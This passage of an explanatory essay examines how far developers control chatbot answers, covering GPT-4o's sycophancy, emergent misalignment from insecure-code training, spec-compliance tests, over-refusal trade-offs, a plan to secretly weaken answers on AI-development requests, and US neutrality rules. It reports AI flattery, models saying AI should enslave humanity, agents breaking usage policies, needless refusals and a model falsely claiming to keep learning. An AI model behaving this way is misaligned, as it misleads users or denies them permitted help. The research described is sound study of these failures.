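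An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If users' approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. If it makes up 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1. Training then makes flattery more likely in every conversation where the scores follow this pattern, although nobody wrote an instruction to flatter and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

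OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it didn't publish the weights or publicly test how much each change contributed. The account is still fairly believable because much of it is embarrassing to the company. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it that could delay a launch. Some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

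A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator offered an explanation closer to the belief that answers are scripted. He claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after OpenAI withdrew the update, and pointed to wording changes that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt late on Sunday night as a quick fix, so the two versions would differ even if training had caused the whole problem. The old wording may have made the flattery worse, though OpenAI didn't mention it as a cause in its account.

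The edit reduced the flattery but didn't end it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could remove the flattery within days, but only by giving up the whole update, including the work on memory and fresher information.

### Training on insecure code

Training a model on one behavior can also change others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior, and the model also gave harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model's behavior conflicts with what its developers or users want.

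Their training data was 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a press summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, gives the main results. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, which was the purpose of the training. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its other answers contained violent advice. The researchers selected the questions, so 20 percent isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

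For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code in an educational setting. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither had the same effect. The result for educational code suggests that the security holes alone weren't enough to cause the effect, and that it mattered whether the user had a good reason to want them. A model that learns to slip insecure code to an unsuspecting person may be learning something more general about how to treat people, but this is a guess. Betley and colleagues say it is still unclear how the behavior spreads between tasks.

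Other researchers have reproduced the effect, and it doesn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, then tried wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and developers are more likely to miss them when checking the training data.

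*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a similar result with OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model. Before the extra training, more than 95 percent of its answers to the test questions were acceptable. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40 percent were misaligned. The rate varied widely among the 44 questions. Those about safety and harm usually produced the most bad answers, but the model also did worse on questions about its worldview and everyday relationship advice. A developer who had tested the model on only a few of these questions could easily have missed the problem.

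These experiments exaggerate what would happen at a company, because commercial post-training mixes many kinds of examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on narrowly harmful advice, but half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only one model, trained on risky financial advice, showed a significant effect, giving misaligned answers 18 percent of the time. Ordinary examples seem to keep the harmful training from affecting a model's other answers, at least in small models.

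Training on a broad mix of material doesn't guarantee that a change will stay confined to its target. OpenAI used a broad mix of training signals for the update that made its chatbot flattering. In the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, the censorship spread to other topics even though most of the training data was ordinary reasoning. A company that tries to train away one slanted answer takes the same kind of risk and has to test many other answers afterwards.

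### How often models follow their makers' rules

If developers had exact control, their models would almost always follow the rules the developers publish. Several groups have measured whether they do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies. It split each company's published rules into separate statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test requests for each statement, and then used language models to judge whether the answers complied.

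The researchers' main measure was deliberately generous, because it used a company's own model to judge that company's answers. Even so, Anthropic's models complied with the rules 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Google's score is the least informative, because the rules used to test its models came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and Google may never have trained its later models to follow them. The researchers also picked test requests that would draw out some bad answers, so the results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

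Some of the failures were in the rules. In one statement in its document, OpenAI told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. When models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations, though most people would probably want the instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a more general version of this problem. Researchers wrote requests that forced models to choose between two values, and linked the cases where models disagreed most to problems in OpenAI's document, such as conflicting principles. In such cases the company hasn't decided exactly which answer it wants, so it can't control the answer exactly.

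OpenAI published its own measurements in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover every section of the Model Spec dealing with text. In one, the app's developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, so when the user asks for three, the only compliant answer is one haiku.

| OpenAI model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
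| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The models from GPT-5 onward are clearly better than GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of the gain comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. Progress is less clear among the later models, since GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, and a grader may miss mistakes that it tends to make itself. The Instant models, which reply without long reasoning, improved by two points. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test counts a trivial style rule as much as an important rule.

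These were simple, everyday requests. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, November 2026) used harder tests. It tested each rule with a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. On the rules that OpenAI's document states as strict requirements, GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 tests, or 36 percent. On the strict rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model failed three of 87.

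That comparison makes OpenAI look worse than it should, partly because its document is harder to follow. Even the two Claude models broke OpenAI's strict rules in about 19 percent of tests. GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI trained more than a year before it published this version of the rules. Rhodes and Singer therefore also tested GPT-5.5, from April 2026, with the plain and the pressured requests. It broke the strict rules in 31.7 percent of these tests, an improvement on GPT-4o's 41.5 percent but still worse than the 22 to 23 percent for the two Claude models, from a competitor.

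The percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI reassess some of the answers, GPT-4o's failure rate was 22.5 percent with one judge and 42.5 percent with the other. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Their method also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which makes the failure rates too high.

Results are more uneven when models act as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering. According to the 2026 forum post *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, all 16 models in one set of tests did things that their makers' usage policies prohibit. The rate ranged from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. Those policies mainly restrict how customers use a model, so breaking one isn't quite the same as breaking a rule about how the model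 should behave.

For newer models, most of the evidence comes from their makers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following its constitution. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. Neither statement includes an overall rate that outsiders could compare with the earlier figures. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that the public evidence has significant gaps and that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications.

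Developers' control over chatbots is improving, and the best models now follow most published rules in most tests. But a chatbot with millions of users will still give many answers that break its developer's rules, so someone who sees one can't infer that the developer wanted it.

### Missed requests and needless refusals

Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 requests and it should refuse 1,000 of them. A filter catches 95 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other 999,000. The company can make it stricter, so that it catches 99 percent but wrongly refuses 3 percent. The numbers of mistakes are

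missed requests = 1,000 × (1 − share caught)

needless refusals = 999,000 × share wrongly refused

The last row of the table adds a better filter, with rates chosen for illustration.

| | Share caught | Share wrongly refused | Missed requests | Needless refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First filter | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Same filter, made stricter | 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 |
| Better filter | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 4,995 |

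With the first filter, only 950 of the 10,940 refusals are correct, or about 9 percent. The filter wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests, and there are 999 of those for every request it should catch. Most people who are refused have therefore asked for something harmless, and they might naturally think that somebody had banned their topic.

Making the filter stricter catches 40 more harmful requests but also refuses 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. It may well be if the 40 people want instructions for a biological weapon, but it almost certainly isn't if they want help writing insults.

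The two kinds of mistakes are connected because a trained filter applies one cut-off to every request, and it scores some harmless requests as more dangerous than some harmful ones. A parent who asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas may use nearly the same words as a person who wants to make the gas. To catch every harmful request, a company has to set the cut-off below the lowest-scoring harmful request, and the filter will then refuse every harmless request that scores above the cut-off. To avoid refusing any harmless request, the company has to set the cut-off above the highest-scoring harmless request, and the filter will then miss every harmful request that scores below it.

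The company can meet both demands only if the scores don't overlap, and moving the cut-off doesn't change the scores. It therefore needs a filter that can tell the requests apart, perhaps by taking the rest of the conversation into account. Even an excellent filter will fail when two people send identical messages with different intentions.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly chose to block almost all questions about biology and pass them to a less capable model, because it feared that people could misuse Fable's knowledge of the subject. It knew that this would frustrate many legitimate users. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that even "What is protein?" set off the filter, although the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

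Anthropic wanted a very broad block and accepted that it would cause mistakes like this one, though nobody there was trying to keep people from learning about protein. The argument from persistence doesn't cover cases where a company knows about an answer and dislikes it, but keeps it because the available ways of removing it would let through something worse.

In Anthropic's tests of hacking-related requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back that summer after withdrawing it, the company acknowledged that a new filter against cyberattacks also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

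OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental warnings. One reason may be safe-completions, a training approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. It rewards the model for giving a safe answer rather than for choosing correctly between answering and refusing, so the model can give the harmless part of the information and leave out the rest. The parent, for example, could learn which products to keep apart without getting a recipe.

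### When "we can't control it" is an excuse

Companies can also misuse these facts. No developer can guarantee what a language model will say in every conversation, which limits what a company can promise. But the company is still responsible for what data it trains the model on, which behavior it rewards, what it tests, and when it releases or withdraws the model.

OpenAI made all of these choices with the flattering version of GPT-4o, including rewarding thumbs-up ratings and releasing the update despite its testers' doubts. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, which it could have done before this one. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility" and didn't claim that it lacked control.

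OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, came closer to an excuse. It said that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, and that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Both points are true, but a company that knows a personality will reach 500 million people has more reason to check it for side effects.

Developers have a better defense when they say that some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that theory alone can't predict every problem and that it learns by releasing models and watching what happens. The flattery case partly supports this, since OpenAI recognized the problem from users' reactions within days. However, the company also decides how many people it learns from. It had already tested the update on a small group, and it later proposed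 an additional phase in which volunteers would test new versions before everyone else got them.

A company that can't correct a model precisely can still keep it from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to the general public. This form of control is crude because it withholds useful answers along with dangerous ones, but the company doesn't have to predict what the model will say.

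Some restrictions are as deliberate as suspicious users believe. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model's answers subtly worse if a request seemed to be about developing advanced language models. It stated in a long technical document that users wouldn't be able to see this. A researcher who suspected the company of weakening an answer on purpose could have been right. After a day of angry reactions, Anthropic announced that it would instead openly pass such requests to an older model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff".

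How much we can infer about a company from a persistent answer therefore depends on how long the company has known about it and how hard it would be to change. OpenAI took about five days to notice the flattery and restore the old model. The political slant of its models is harder to excuse, because it was still strong in the Washington Post's test about a year after Westwood and his coauthors had shown that one instruction could reduce it.

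## How the belief shapes demands on chatbot behavior

No study seems to have measured whether believing that chatbot answers are scripted changes the rules people want for chatbots. Researchers have asked people how chatbots work and what rules chatbots should follow, but not in the same study. They could easily test for an effect by showing half the participants the machine video by Chen and colleagues, then asking everyone to write rules for a chatbot and say how many failures they would accept.

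Until somebody does this, the only evidence is the demands, and a demand that fits the belief may have another source. For example, parents tell their children never to lie, though they don't believe children are programmed.

### Four demands that fit the belief

If a chatbot's answers were lines in a file, developers could meet a demand that it never do something by deleting the bad lines. In a language model, training and filters can make an answer rare but can't rule it out. The demand is still sound where the harm is grave, because a company can combine several safeguards to get as close to zero as possible and keep a product off the market if it fails too often. "Never" also works well as a rule for employees. For example, a company can ensure that its staff never write an instruction to favor a candidate, although nobody can guarantee that the chatbot will never favor one.

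Other people want one particular answer removed, as Brian Hood did when ChatGPT falsely linked him to bribery. They deserve a quick remedy, even a crude one such as a block on the name. But blocking one name doesn't help the next person the chatbot makes false claims about. It is better to demand that the company address that type of error and show that it has tested similar questions about other people.

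Companies can't switch a chatbot to a neutral position, because even a raw model doesn't have one. They can still reduce the slant that users see, and people can ask them to do so without a theory of what causes it. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall stressed that they had studied how users perceive the models, not the companies' motives.

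Some critics also want the company to name whoever wrote an offensive answer. This is reasonable when a person changed a system prompt, as with Grok's instruction about South Africa. If the model learned a slant in training, there may be no one to name. The public can still fairly ask who approved the guidelines for raters, chose the tests and decided to release the model.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

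In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

The 1,002 participants were roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that all had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered unsuitable, 275 statements remained.

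Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. To find statements that both groups liked, Huang and colleagues multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement that half of one group rejected could not reach it, even with full support from the other group. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles.

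Many members of the public wrote absolute statements, such as that the AI should never control humans, override the law, provide misinformation or be harmful to anyone. None of these went into training in that form. In Anthropic's method, a grader model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, so the researchers reworded almost every statement as a comparison. "Never sexually harass" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", and the misinformation rule became an instruction to choose the response least intended to provide it.

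The rewording shows how this kind of training turns an absolute rule into guidance for choosing between two answers. If both contain misinformation, the grader still has to pick one. Two principles kept some of the public's firmness by adding "Do NOT choose" for answers that show people how to harm themselves or break the law, but they too could only influence which answer the grader picked.

The word "never" in participants' rules doesn't prove that they had a script in mind. The organizers used it in two of their starting statements, including one about conspiracy theories. None of the public statements printed in the paper mentions programming or code. One participant wrote that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This person was thinking about training, which is close to the opposite of believing in a script, although the instructions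 had already told participants that their rules would train a chatbot.

The clearest misconception is in a statement that the organizers removed. Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives the example that the AI should take its information "from the latest and most updated database", which again reflects the database theory. The organizers also removed statements that were technically infeasible or about what the product could do, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. These decisions were sensible for training a model, but they would have removed many of the statements most likely to reveal a wrong theory. The participants had also passed a test of familiarity with AI, so this exercise can't show how common such theories are among the public.

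### What the public's rules did to the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. It also answered directly when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.

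So ordinary people who had probably never trained a model wrote rules that improved one. But several rules had effects that their authors are unlikely to have wanted:

- Somebody asked for an AI that isn't scary. The model trained on that principle refused to tell a very scary story about death, although the user had requested one.
- The public wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model claimed that it was continuously learning and improving, which was false.
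- Several principles called for balance and objectivity. On survey questions about politics, the model seemed to refuse more often, and its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well.

Huang and colleagues offer these links as likely explanations, since they could not directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution. They chose some of the test questions to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such effects were.

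Early versions of both models had a worse problem. They might answer "hey" by apologizing for their previous responses and calling them harmful. Anthropic traced this to training data that rewarded harmless answers much more than helpful ones. Neither constitution had a rule requiring such apologies. The developers fixed the problem by giving the harmlessness data less weight, a decision the thousand participants had no part in.

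Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. About half of the ideas overlap, and the public's list puts more emphasis on impartiality. Some of the public's principles conflict. One favors answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favor the most courteous or least toxic answer. The researchers left the model to settle such conflicts. People who imagine each rule as a separate line of code may see no conflict between them, but people who write laws and school rules contradict themselves too.

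### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by asking people to judge finished answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec.

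People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible.

The 80 percent figure is a little hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for that reason, and not because the Model Spec reflected their views. OpenAI also never asked participants whether they liked the changes it drew from their answers.

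Ranking answers is a fairer task than writing rules for people who misunderstand how chatbots work, because someone who thinks OpenAI typed in all four answers can still say which one is best. The weakness is that participants judged each case separately. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which a participant could approve without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. A ranking therefore shows the developer what participants prefer, but not whether they would accept the drawbacks.

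OpenAI has released the participants' input as a dataset, but nobody appears to have searched it for explanations that assume chatbot answers are scripted.

### Judging the manner of a refusal

People who complain about a chatbot's refusals often assume that somebody banned a topic. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that people's judgments depend much more on how a chatbot replies than on why the user asked.

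The study's 480 American participants each read eight requests together with a motive to imagine. For example, someone asking how to check a person's academic achievements might be an employer verifying a job application or someone trying to break into a university's records. The chatbot then gave a full answer, a vague answer with no mention that anything was left out, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggested something safer, or a flat refusal. Participants rated how ethically appropriate the reply was from 1 to 7.

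| Reply | Average rating for ethical appropriateness |
| --- | --- |
| Full answer | 6.0 |
| Vague answer | 5.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | 4.5 |
| Refusal that offers something safer | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 3.6 |

The type of reply accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in these ratings (eta squared = 0.219), compared with 0.04 percent (0.0004) for whether the user's motive was innocent or malicious.

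This doesn't mean that people want chatbots to help criminals. The participants were only playing a part, the requests sounded harmless, and the researchers had made sure that even the full answers contained nothing dangerous. The effect of a reply also depended on the motive, since participants reacted worse to most refusals when they were playing a malicious user. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask participants who they thought had written the replies, so the study provides no direct evidence about the scripting belief.

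Some demands to lift a ban may really be complaints about being turned away. As the filter calculation showed, most refusals may go to people with harmless requests, and a curt "I can't answer that" treats them all as suspects. A company could meet part of the demand by changing how its chatbot refuses, without changing the limits.

The best-liked kind of refusal, a deliberately vague answer, has a serious drawback because it hides that the chatbot is holding something back. People who suspect hidden rules would be right to object if they found out, as researchers did when Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. A short answer that openly states its limits might keep most of the benefit, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one.

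### Guarantees and their price

The nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 Americans from 29 January to 4 February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 90 percent thought it important for somebody to verify that AI products for children are "safe" before children use them. Respondents wanted policymakers to provide guardrails and keep the United States dominant in AI. Support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent if it meant giving up some American control.

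Wanting guarantees is consistent with believing that developers control chatbots exactly. But the drop in support was about diplomacy, which has nothing to do with how chatbots work, and people also resist trade-offs on taxes and roads. Fathom found that support for the top priorities, including child safety and corporate accountability, held up even when the questions stated the trade-offs.

The demand for verification is sound in any case. Safety testers set a standard for car seats, test against it and accept some remaining risk that a seat won't save a child in a crash. It would be a mistake to expect that a chatbot "verified as safe" can't produce a harmful sentence.

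### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is the most important official demand of this kind. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

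"Encode into outputs" sounds like hand-programming, but the word "intentionally" makes the rule narrower than many critics of chatbots would like. A developer doesn't break the rule if a model unintentionally picks up a slant from the web or from its raters. A developer who writes a slant into a published system prompt may not break it either, because users can read the prompt. The rule clearly forbids only a slant that is both deliberate and hidden. It is less clear whether a developer may knowingly leave a slant in place.

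The sentence before it has no such limit. It requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas. A vendor could violate this unintentionally, so the order combines a rule about developers' conduct with a rule about results.

The order describes some of the technology accurately. It defines a language model as one trained on vast datasets, and directs officials to allow for technical limitations. Vendors can meet its requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. The order is less reliable on the altered popes and founding fathers, which it attributes to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements". The better evidence suggests that they resulted from words Google added to users' requests.

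### From disclosure to "ensure"

The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated 11 December 2025, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. An agency buying a language model must ask for the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. It may also ask about training, system prompts, filters, tests for bias, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

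That longer list covers most sources of slant, and an official who used all of it would have a good chance of telling a written instruction from a learned behavior. One suggested test, comparing a model's answers to pairs of political requests, can reveal a slant whether or not anyone intended it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance doesn't ban any model and mainly requires information. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This is a weakness, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of bias in their own models share it. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued a letter on applying the guidance to its own purchases.

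The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further in drafting a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that an AI system followed the principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped the commercial-efforts wording, so contractors would have to ensure that the system followed them.

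This comes closer to assuming exact control. CGP (2026), a group that represents contractors, objected that most of its members only use language models or build them into other products, and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The group has an interest in lighter duties, but it is right that its members' control is limited. A company that resells access to somebody else's model can add a system prompt, test the results or choose another supplier, but it can't retrain the model.

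Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the clause as requiring contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in accordance with the principles. A contractor could meet that requirement even if the model sometimes gave a slanted answer, but could not fully meet a requirement to ensure neutral answers.

The principles also don't define neutrality precisely enough for anyone to know when a model has failed. EPIC, a privacy group, warned with its coalition partners that an undefined standard would let the government decide who complies, and could push developers to adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power. A published test with a fixed pass mark would address much of this objection, although officials would still have to choose the questions.

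### Inquiries into "censorship"

Legislators and state officials have mostly demanded documents. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor speech. Such records can show whether officials applied pressure, but not how much any request changed a model's answers.

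Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta that July after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal records of how the companies shaped such answers. Those records could include an instruction about Trump, a filter or slanted guidelines for raters. If they included none of these, the ranking could still have come from training text, and Bailey would still not know why it occurred. Someone who believes the answers are scripted may take the lack of such records as a sign of concealment. It would be more informative to ask the chatbots the same question many times, changing the order of the presidents, and to ask a similar question on which Democrats might expect to do badly.

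Senator Marsha Blackburn made a simpler demand in late 2025, after Google's model Gemma invented a rape allegation against her. "Shut it down until you can control it," she wrote to the company. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available through the API. Blackburn also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, which one false answer can't establish. Her demand doesn't depend on such bias, or on anyone having written the allegation. It makes control a condition for offering the product. How much control is enough remains an open question, because by a strict standard no company could offer any language model.

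A more recent dispute began when Gemini judged all 100 US senators against its hate speech policy and named several Republicans but no Democrats. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* cites this in covering a report by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The report calls on companies to disclose how they design their systems, which values they prioritize, how they test for bias and safety, and what incidents occur after release. Its stated goal is to let the public evaluate chatbots, not to control what they say.

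This demand remains more reasonable than the others once people learn that chatbot answers aren't scripted. Critics need design documents and stated values to see what the company intended, and test results and incident reports to see how the chatbot actually behaves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar case for publishing rules, because more people can then question and improve them. But publication helps only if it is complete, and xAI's published prompts were incomplete.

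### Good ends and mistaken means

One could reply that these misunderstandings don't matter much. People don't need to know how an engine works to demand a car that stops when they brake. The people in Kempton's study who turned the thermostat up too high misunderstood the furnace, but the house really was cold. On this view, the public should say what it wants from chatbots, and engineers should work out how to provide it.

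The reply is largely right, and the public constitution supports it. Its statements were useful after translation, whatever the people who wrote them believed about how chatbots work. Requiring people to understand next-word prediction before they complain about bias would exclude most of the people chatbots affect.

But people who misunderstand how chatbots are made may leave their demands incomplete. Someone who thinks developers can make a chatbot neutral without losing anything else has no reason to consider how many useful answers they would give up for neutrality. The engineers then have to decide, and they may do so in the company's favor or without noticing that they have made a choice. Anthropic's staff chose the cut-off for consensus, merged the statements and set the balance between harmless and helpful answers. They disclosed this, which is more than most companies do, but the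 public had no say in these choices.

The belief that chatbot answers are scripted can also lead people to accept a poor remedy. Critics who think a person wrote an answer may be satisfied when the company fires one employee or deletes one line, even if the model goes on giving similar answers. So it helps if a demand states its trade-offs and lets outsiders check whether the company has met it.

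### Turning "program it not to take sides" into a norm

Suppose a group of voters demands that a company program its chatbot not to take sides. They word the demand as if the chatbot followed a script, but what they want is clear enough for the company to act on.

The group first has to decide where the rule applies. Most people would include disputes about values, such as gun laws or the death penalty, and exclude questions that evidence has settled, such as whether the moon landing happened. They would probably also let users ask for a speech on one side, provided the chatbot helps both sides equally. The norm could then read:

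*On political disputes that turn mainly on values, the chatbot explains the main positions fairly and does not recommend one. If a user asks for the case for one side, it helps as well as it would help the other side. It states established facts plainly, whichever side they favor.*

To test the norm, independent testers write 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a speech for stricter gun laws and a speech against them. They keep the pairs secret so the company can't train the model on them. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans compare the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. A pair counts as one-sided if most judges from each party think the chatbot favored the same side. Human judges are expensive, but the study by Westwood and his coauthors shows that a large panel is feasible.

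A chatbot could pass this test by refusing every request or by treating every fact as a matter of opinion, so the testers also count refusals and add 1,000 factual questions that sound political but have clear answers.

| What the testers count | Tolerated rate |
| --- | --- |
| One-sided pairs, in either direction | 5% of pairs |
| Net lean: pairs that favor one party minus pairs that favor the other | 1% of pairs |
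| Refusals of reasonable political requests | 3% of requests |
| Established facts presented as open disputes | 2% of factual questions |

A test of 1,000 pairs only estimates the true rate. If 40 pairs are one-sided, the measured rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the true rate could be above 5 percent. To be reasonably sure of meeting the limit, the company can have at most 38 one-sided pairs.

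The limit on net lean matters because a chatbot can make few mistakes and still make them mostly in one direction. Suppose that 30 of those 38 pairs favor the left and 8 favor the right. The chatbot meets the first requirement, but its net lean is 22 pairs, or 2.2 percent, more than twice the limit. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if its mistakes had no political direction.

Voters who wanted no side-taking at all may dislike a tolerated rate of 5 percent, but no test can confirm a rate of zero. Even if all 1,000 pairs were balanced, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The group could set a much lower limit for the worst failures, such as telling people whom to vote for. Showing that these happen less than once in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

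The table also shows some of the drawbacks of the norm, which allows up to 30,000 refusals per million reasonable political requests and 20,000 muddled answers per million factual questions. Answers will tend to be longer, since they have to cover more than one position, and people who want to know what the chatbot "thinks" about abortion won't find out. A group that cares more about plain speaking than balance could allow more one-sided answers and fewer muddled ones. Public input exercises could ask people to make that choice.

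The norm leaves the method to the company. The company might first add a sentence to the system prompt, which is quick, and retrain the model if that doesn't work. After either change, the testers would have to repeat the whole set of tests, because a model that takes sides less often may also have started to refuse more often.
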